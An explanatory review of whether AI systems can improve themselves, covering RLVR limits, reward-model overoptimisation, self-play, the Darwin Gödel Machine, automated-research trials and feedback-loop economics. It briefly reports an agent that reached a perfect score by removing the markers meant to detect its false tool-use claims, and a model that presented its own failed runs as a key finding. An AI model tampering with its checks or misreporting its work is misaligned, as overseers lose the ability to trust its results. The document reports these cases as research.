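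Other experiments also indicate that early loss of variety is harmful. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), a small model trained with GRPO stopped improving at about step 175, just as its entropy ran out, while a version with controlled entropy kept improving. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that models whose entropy fell faster generally did worse on tests.

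But a model can improve while its outputs become less varied. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which researchers trained a model directly to reduce its entropy and its performance improved, much as sharpening can help without any outside reward. Entropy would also fall in a model that had learned one reliable way to solve every problem, and that model wouldn't need to explore. Low entropy is a problem only if the model still gets answers wrong and no longer tries alternatives.

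### New ability or likelier answers

If training mainly moves probability onto answers the model could already give, the untrained model sets a limit on what training can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by allowing models many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

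pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one 10% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and reduces the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in several families of models, on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR does not create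 fundamentally new reasoning, but that training on a stronger model's solutions can.

Lucky guesses could explain part of the reversal. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time, and a model with more varied answers gains more from guessing. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the results on code, because a program has to pass every test.

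Others replied that the training had been too short. Khatri and colleagues describe a run called ProRL, in which a small model learned strategies beyond those of its base model after about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours of training on a mix of reasoning tasks. Their own run was 3.5 times as long, but they measured the average pass rate, which can't settle the dispute.

In 2026, Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes when they trained two models on the same mathematics problems and tested them with up to 1,024 attempts. The most common result was the one Yue and colleagues had found, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base models rarely solved, one model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

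Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods that one of these models used before and after training, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. The base model may have already used these methods occasionally, because a method it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that moving probability between existing strategies can either widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves.

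Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, goes further and proves a theorem in which every gain in first-attempt success makes some problems harder. In the proof, a model chooses from a fixed list of strategies, and training only changes how often it chooses each one. If each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, making one strategy more likely makes another less likely, and the problems that depend on the other strategy become harder. The two-problem example shows this trade-off. The trade-off disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, because the model can then switch to it without making any problem harder.

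Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can only move along the frontier of reasoning and never widen it. But the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies with fixed success rates, which rules out a model learning a new strategy or getting better at an old one. The theorem therefore explains how the reversal can happen but doesn't prove that it must.

A more practical obstacle is that a model can't learn from a problem it never solves. GRPO generates a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward r with the group's average:

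advantage = (r − mean of group) / (standard deviation of group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, the rewards and advantages are all zero (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance of solving it in a group of 16, so it usually learns nothing from that problem.

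In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got around this limit with a little outside help. They gave each model 256 attempts at every problem to find those at the edge of its ability. In each of three rounds, a teacher supplied worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, and the model then trained with reinforcement learning on a larger set. Across five models with 7 billion or 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR reduced it by half a point. Because the teacher's solutions are an outside signal, the experiment doesn't show that reward alone can take a model past its limits. The most capable system would also have no stronger model to learn from.

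The distinction between a new ability and a more likely answer also becomes less useful when the probabilities are small. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), which intervened on a base model as it worked on hard competition problems, attributes the effect of reinforcement learning to a few decisions that the base model would not make. Suppose a solution needs five such decisions and the base model makes each of them 1% of the time, so that it finds the solution once in ten billion attempts. If training raised each probability to 50%, the model would succeed about once in 32 attempts. The base model could already produce every part of the solution, but only the trained model could solve the problem in practice.

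Training directly on that problem would almost never produce a reward. But easier problems might need only one of the five decisions, and a model that makes that decision 1% of the time has a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of 16 attempts. The model can later combine the decisions if what it learns on easier problems carries over. This requires problems at many levels of difficulty and a checker that grades all of them correctly.

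### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics meets those conditions unusually well because people can supply problems of any difficulty and a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof. The results of autumn 2026 are therefore the best evidence of how far AI can go with a reliable outside signal.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a Lean-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found without human input. In November, both companies released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports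 in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs have Lean versions.

Nobody had written these proofs before, so no model could have copied them from its training text. Human knowledge was therefore not the ceiling in this domain.

The proofs are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because a system that proves a theorem also draws on its pre-training and on the computation it spends searching. Separating these effects would require giving the base model the same checker and number of attempts. Yue and colleagues' claim could still be true of these systems if the base models had some tiny probability of producing the proofs.

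The results also don't carry over easily to work without a checker. Lean can verify that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is interesting, and people had chosen these questions decades earlier. Parts of AI research can also be checked, such as making a program run faster while giving the same output. It is much harder to check whether a line of research is worth a year of effort, so a developer who trains a model on such judgements has to use a less reliable reward.

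### When more optimisation does harm

For tasks where answers can't be checked automatically, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score only approximates what people want, and if training pushes it high enough, the answers get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

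Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have been too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold reward.

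They measured how far the language model had moved by

d = √KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised model from the starting one. They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. With the starting reward set to zero, the gold reward followed

R_bon(d) = d(α − βd)

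R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are positive and differ between the methods. Roughly, α measures the benefit of following the proxy, and β measures the damage from following it too far. The reward peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, it is α − β log d − β, because the derivative of d log d is log d + 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
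|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 2 times the peak distance | 2.72 times the peak distance |

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2 corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. At d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, the gold reward falls to 0.75, even though the chosen answer has a higher proxy score than at d = 2.

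Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Their reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite.

Random error in the proxy would not fully explain the decline. If the proxy score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the true reward on average, though by less than expected. Since the gold reward falls, optimisation must be selecting answers that the proxy systematically overrates.

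Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the peak gold reward, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its reward peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing movement away from the starting model, a common precaution. The penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the best gold reward at a given distance, but they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

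Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits their results well when GPT-4 judges the answers.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the divergence, the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

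√min(log M, K)

How far a developer can safely move the model depends on the data. If K is much smaller than log M, some of the possible gain goes unused, and if it is much larger, the model starts to exploit the proxy's errors.

More data moves the peak, but very slowly. Leaving constants aside, the attainable gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by about 40%. Another 40% would take about 90 billion, because doubling log M means squaring M. Aouad and colleagues tested this rule with proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and a gold model of 70 billion, and it fitted well, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, log M fitted almost as well as its square root, so the exact form is uncertain.

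A self-improving system that kept optimising against the same reward model would peak and then get worse, while its measured reward kept rising. Adding comparisons of the same kind would help only a little. But Aouad and colleagues assume that someone chooses the pairs in advance, without knowing which answers the reward model overrates. Developers can instead collect new judgements on the current model's answers, where the reward model's errors do the most damage. Aouad and colleagues leave open how much faster the reward could grow with these new judgements.

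## What self-improvement loops have achieved in practice

The rules of a board game decide who has won, so a program can't win by exploiting a flawed reward model. This helps explain why self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, was the first kind of self-improvement loop to go far beyond human ability.

### Self-play in Go and chess

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with random weights and no human games. Its network took a Go position and returned a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, a search used the network to explore 1,600 continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network made the search stronger, which produced better games to train on.

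After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. Without search during play, its rating was 3,055, so search added more than 2,000 points.

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading program, after four hours of training, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. In both programs, the loop changed only the network's weights. DeepMind's engineers had chosen the network design, the search and the training method.

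KataGo, an open-source Go program, shows how much human design choices matter. Its creator, David Wu, reported in 2019 that a set of improvements cut the computation needed for self-play by a factor of about 50 compared with similar programs. One was training the network to also predict who would control each point at the end of the game. In late 2020 KataGo began a long public training run, in which volunteers' computers play the games. Some of its later gains came from more games, and some came from Wu switching to larger and better-designed networks, a change self-play can't make.

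KataGo became much stronger than any person but still did not play optimally. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the best adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Amateurs could beat this adversary, but it beat KataGo by getting it to build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a threat that KataGo detected too late. More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but it still won 72% of games when KataGo explored ten million continuations per move. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

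Elo ratings hide this weakness because they summarise results against a particular pool of opponents. Let w(π, o) be the expected score of strategy π against opponent o. Optimal play means choosing π to maximise the worst case,

min over all o of w(π, o)

whereas self-play trains π mainly against opponents that resemble it. A mistake that none of those opponents exploits costs nothing in training, so the loop has no reason to correct it.

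Wu later added examples of the ring attack to KataGo's training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defense and two others by training new adversaries against each.

| Repair | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new adversaries | 81% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 78% |

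Some of the repairs stopped the old attacks, but most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. Although Go has a perfect outside signal and allows unlimited practice, years of self-play still left a weakness that a much smaller targeted search could find. Such weaknesses would presumably be harder to find in a system that does research, because nobody can play thousands of games against it.

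### Proof before change

A program that tests itself by playing can miss a weakness that a proof would rule out. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. It runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function, which gives a value to each outcome. It switches to new code once it has proved that

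U(switch now) > U(keep searching)

where U is the expected utility over the rest of the machine's life. The right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite that the machine might find later. Schmidhuber's theorem says that each rewrite is therefore globally optimal in a specific sense, provided that the axioms are consistent: switching at once is worth more than waiting for an alternative. The machine would not make a small improvement if it could expect to do better by holding out for a larger one.

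The theorem does not ensure that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some useful changes cannot be proved useful from the axioms, and other changes have proofs too long to find. The theorem's guarantee is also only as reliable as the axioms' description of the world. AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so finding proofs is less of an obstacle than it was in 2003. But nobody has axioms that would prove a new optimiser or dataset will make a language model a better researcher, so a Gödel machine in charge of a language model's training might well leave the model unchanged.

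### Changing code by trial

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests changes to its code instead of proving that they help. It starts with a coding agent, a language model with a few tools for reading and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, and that agent looks at its failures and proposes a change to its own code. The system then tests the new version on a coding benchmark. The archive also keeps versions that work but score lower, so later rounds can build on them. This partly answers Yampolskiy's worry that a system which never accepts a temporary decline will miss better designs.

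Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and choose among them. The language model's weights and the procedure for picking agents from the archive stayed the same throughout.

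Replacing the model mattered more than rewriting the code around it. Anthropic reports that models went from scoring in the low single digits on SWE-bench to saturating it in two years. The value of rewriting also seems to depend on the model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach did better than more structured pipelines with a strong model, but worse with one of medium ability.

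Running more copies of a model is also a poor substitute for a better model. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 software issues and found at least one issue that no agent solved. A majority failed on 23 issues (42%), so a majority vote would have failed on those too. Agents from different companies might make more varied mistakes, but the experiment did not include any.

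The Darwin Gödel Machine also showed why an agent must not be able to tamper with its own test. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect those false claims.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves other programs rather than its own code. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the better ones become the starting point for more proposals. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. A scheduling rule it found recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

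AlphaEvolve also contributed to its own successors. It made one part of Gemini's training code 23% faster on average, which shortened training by 1%. That part therefore took up only about 5% of training time, so even eliminating it would have shortened training by only about 5%. AlphaEvolve's developers described such gains as moderate and said the feedback loop takes months.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list several successors from 2026 that use the same basic approach.

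| Loop | What it changes | What scores the change |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's Autoresearch | Training code for a small transformer | Training loss or efficiency |
| Prime Intellect's NanoGPT Speedrun | Training set-ups for a small language model | Training speed and model quality |
| Weco's AIDE2 | Tools and instructions of an automated experimenter | Results on separate benchmarks |

Prime Intellect's agents beat the human baseline. AIDE2 comes closest to self-improvement because it improves a system for running experiments. In all three cases, though, people decided in advance what would count as an improvement.

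### Fixed goals in AI research

Anthropic tests every model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

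Anthropic warns against reading this as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If the fastest version does the same arithmetic on the same chip, the original must have used less than 2% of the chip's capacity to leave room for a 52-fold speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started with the same code.

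A second experiment gave Claude more freedom. Anthropic asked a group of agents how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that they recovered:

(strong model's result − weak supervisor's result) / (result with correct answers − weak supervisor's result)

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents spent ten times as long as the two combined. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring. The agents' score also had little room left to improve, so further progress would need a harder problem.

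### Research questions without a score

An AI system that does research also has to decide what to test and when a result is good enough. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences to test how well their systems do this. One of three papers by Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold of a 2025 workshop. But acceptance is a noisy measure, and developers can choose not to report rejections. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

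Kirgis and colleagues therefore tried what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables differ from the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credits for experiments.

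The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They objected to poorly chosen data, weak reasoning and writing that was almost impossible to follow. But they were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help.

The problems began after the first results. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no suitable detector existed, although it had more than 100 hours left. AI reviewers rejected the drafts for up to fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished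 with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

When the second question was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, the agent failed in similar ways. It found a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had mostly used artificial changes, but it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving little to test its best idea at scale.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the best models available.

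Epoch AI, a research group, gave newer models a broader test using its own work. In the first round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They had about as much context as a new employee, one attempt at each task and no human help. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A person would have had to revise or reject every piece of work.

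Like the agents in the shadow evaluations, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automatic score might not have caught this, because the experiment ran and produced numbers.

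Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that all six models fell short of the standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

An average like the 65% in October can make models seem closer to the standard than they are. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time. Even with a 90% chance for each, it would meet them all 35% of the time. But models can already do some of Epoch's work. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

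### Why the tests disagree

When a fixed score measures the result of each change, an agent doesn't need good judgement about which changes to try, as long as each trial takes little time and compute. For example, if only one change in a hundred makes a program faster, an agent that tries 500 changes has a 99% chance of finding at least one that works, and it can identify which by timing the program after each change.

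In open-ended research, the agent must also design the test, and a bad test can lead it to discard a good idea. If an experiment is so small that it detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that gives up after one negative result will abandon a correct hypothesis 70% of the time. With six correct hypotheses, it would abandon all of them 12% of the time and might conclude that nothing works. The agents in the shadow evaluations made this kind of mistake when they rejected ideas after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data.

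The same weakness appeared when Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software around the agents, using records of earlier failures. The model made broad changes based on single cases, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine also makes many unhelpful changes, but it tests each one on a benchmark. Testing changes comparably on six-day research projects would require many projects and many expert reviews.

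Some of the disagreement is also about what "open-ended" means. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another Claude model, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a software upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to find the setting responsible. Nobody told Claude how to find the cause, but success was easy to recognize because the crashes stopped, whereas a research question about personas has no such signal.

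Developers might eventually be able to use AI reviewers' verdicts as a training reward, if the reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers and the human experts rejected both papers, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. Testing the AI reviewers properly would require good papers as well as bad ones.

How much these failures limit self-improvement depends on how AI companies make progress. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of frontier AI development requires open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores. If it is mostly the latter, current agents could do much of the work while people choose which scores to raise. Chen and colleagues describe a problem that could still build up over time, known as "scientific amnesia". Some automated research systems get better results from one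 campaign to the next without learning anything about how to do research better.

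## How strong the feedback in AI research is now

Agents that do poorly at open-ended research can still speed up the rest of AI development. Whether that speed-up compounds depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the research that produces the next one. Economists have begun to estimate this from public figures, and in autumn 2026 METR examined one company's internal data.

### A chain of elasticities

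Cunningham and colleagues treat the feedback as a chain. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Elasticities multiply along the chain. For example, if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability adds 0.4% to research effort, then a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.8% to research effort.

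The added effort also has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which enters through r, the return to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if

r × a × b > 1

where a is the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability, and b is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency. In the growth equation for fully automated research, doubling the efficiency doubled the labour, so a × b was 1 and only r mattered. People still do much of the work now, so a × b is probably smaller. If it were 0.8, as in the example, r would have to exceed 1.25.

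The loop can also weaken as it runs, for the same reason as in Amdahl's law. If training depends on two processes that each take half the computation and AI can improve only one, overall efficiency never quite doubles. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve holds it back.

### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues applied the formula to figures available in September 2026. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both had roughly tripled each year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across past models, doubling training compute added about 4.5 points, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

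With r = 1, each doubling of efficiency must at least double research effort. Doubling research effort over 4.5 points means increasing it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

The estimate of the actual gain is cruder. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

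Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four times as fast. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points is only 4% a point. Staff time is also only one input to research. If it makes up a third of the cost, quadrupling it multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6, or 3% a point.

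But an average over 16 points can hide a rising return. Suppose productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but each of the first twelve points would have raised productivity by 6% and each of the last four by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising, and their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

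The input with the weakest evidence is a, the response of research effort to capability. Nobody has published an experiment that measures how much more research the same team completes with a slightly better model. The value of r is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated for several of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, assuming in each case that research effort grows threefold a year.

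| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pre-training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pre-training, frontier models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (pre-training, value used) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all of training) | 2.10 | 7% |

In the last row, a gain of 9% would be enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

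### Naam's estimate

Naam's estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak comes from the same model. With a gain of 9% per point, the loop would be less than 2 times too weak, so nearly all of the difference must come from the inputs.

Estimating *a* from spending instead of surveys can give a figure like Naam's. If a company divides its research budget well, the contribution of AI labour is proportional to its share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite older estimates implying that one more point of capability is equivalent to roughly 15–30% more copies of the model. If AI labour took 10% of research spending, a point would add 1.5–3% to research effort, which is a tenth to a fifth of the threshold. The 10% is only an illustration because no AI company publishes this share.

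The share is probably growing quickly. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. AI labour may therefore no longer be a small expense compared with salaries, though experiments could cost much more than either. The 15–30% figure is also weak because it rests on 2023 work that combined two studies with different tasks and different generations of models.

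In an essay published in September, Naam cited the absence of visible acceleration as one of his arguments. Six weeks later, METR published an estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. Naam had allowed for such a surprise, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed. Noah Smith, who published the essay, found it cogent but dependent on many assumptions. He also questioned how much the dispute matters in practice, since AI is improving very fast even without an explosion.

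### Estimates of r

The 15% threshold applies to research done jointly by people and AI. For fully automated research, Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all high enough for progress to accelerate. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow down.

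Chan and colleagues use the averages of these central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months. With these values, the growth rate of software rises as A^0.39, so a tenfold increase takes log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings of A, which they round up to nine. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The result is sensitive to r, as shown by changing λ while keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

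| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 121% | never |
| 1.0 | 100% | never |
| 1.2 | 87% | 31 months |
| 1.39 (average used) | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 53% | 9 months |

The average λ of 1.40 looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Some of the progress may have come from computing power, which grew along with the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look higher than it would be with fixed compute. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take 23 months, but a lower λ could also bring r below 1.

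Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by the number of people who publish papers in a field. If neighbouring fields contribute ideas and their workforce grows at a different rate, the estimate of r will be wrong. Most estimates also leave out improvements after pre-training, so they may understate what researchers achieve.

### The compute bottleneck

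A large automated workforce would still have to test its ideas on a limited number of chips. How much this slows progress depends on whether researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing and choosing experiments better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights on compute K and labour L, research effort is

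F = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), with s = (σ − 1)/σ

The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. In the table, compute stays at 1 and only the number of researchers increases.

| Researchers | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 2.00 |

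When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort no matter how many researchers there are. Software progress could then explode only if each improvement made the next so much easier that even a constant human staff could have produced the explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

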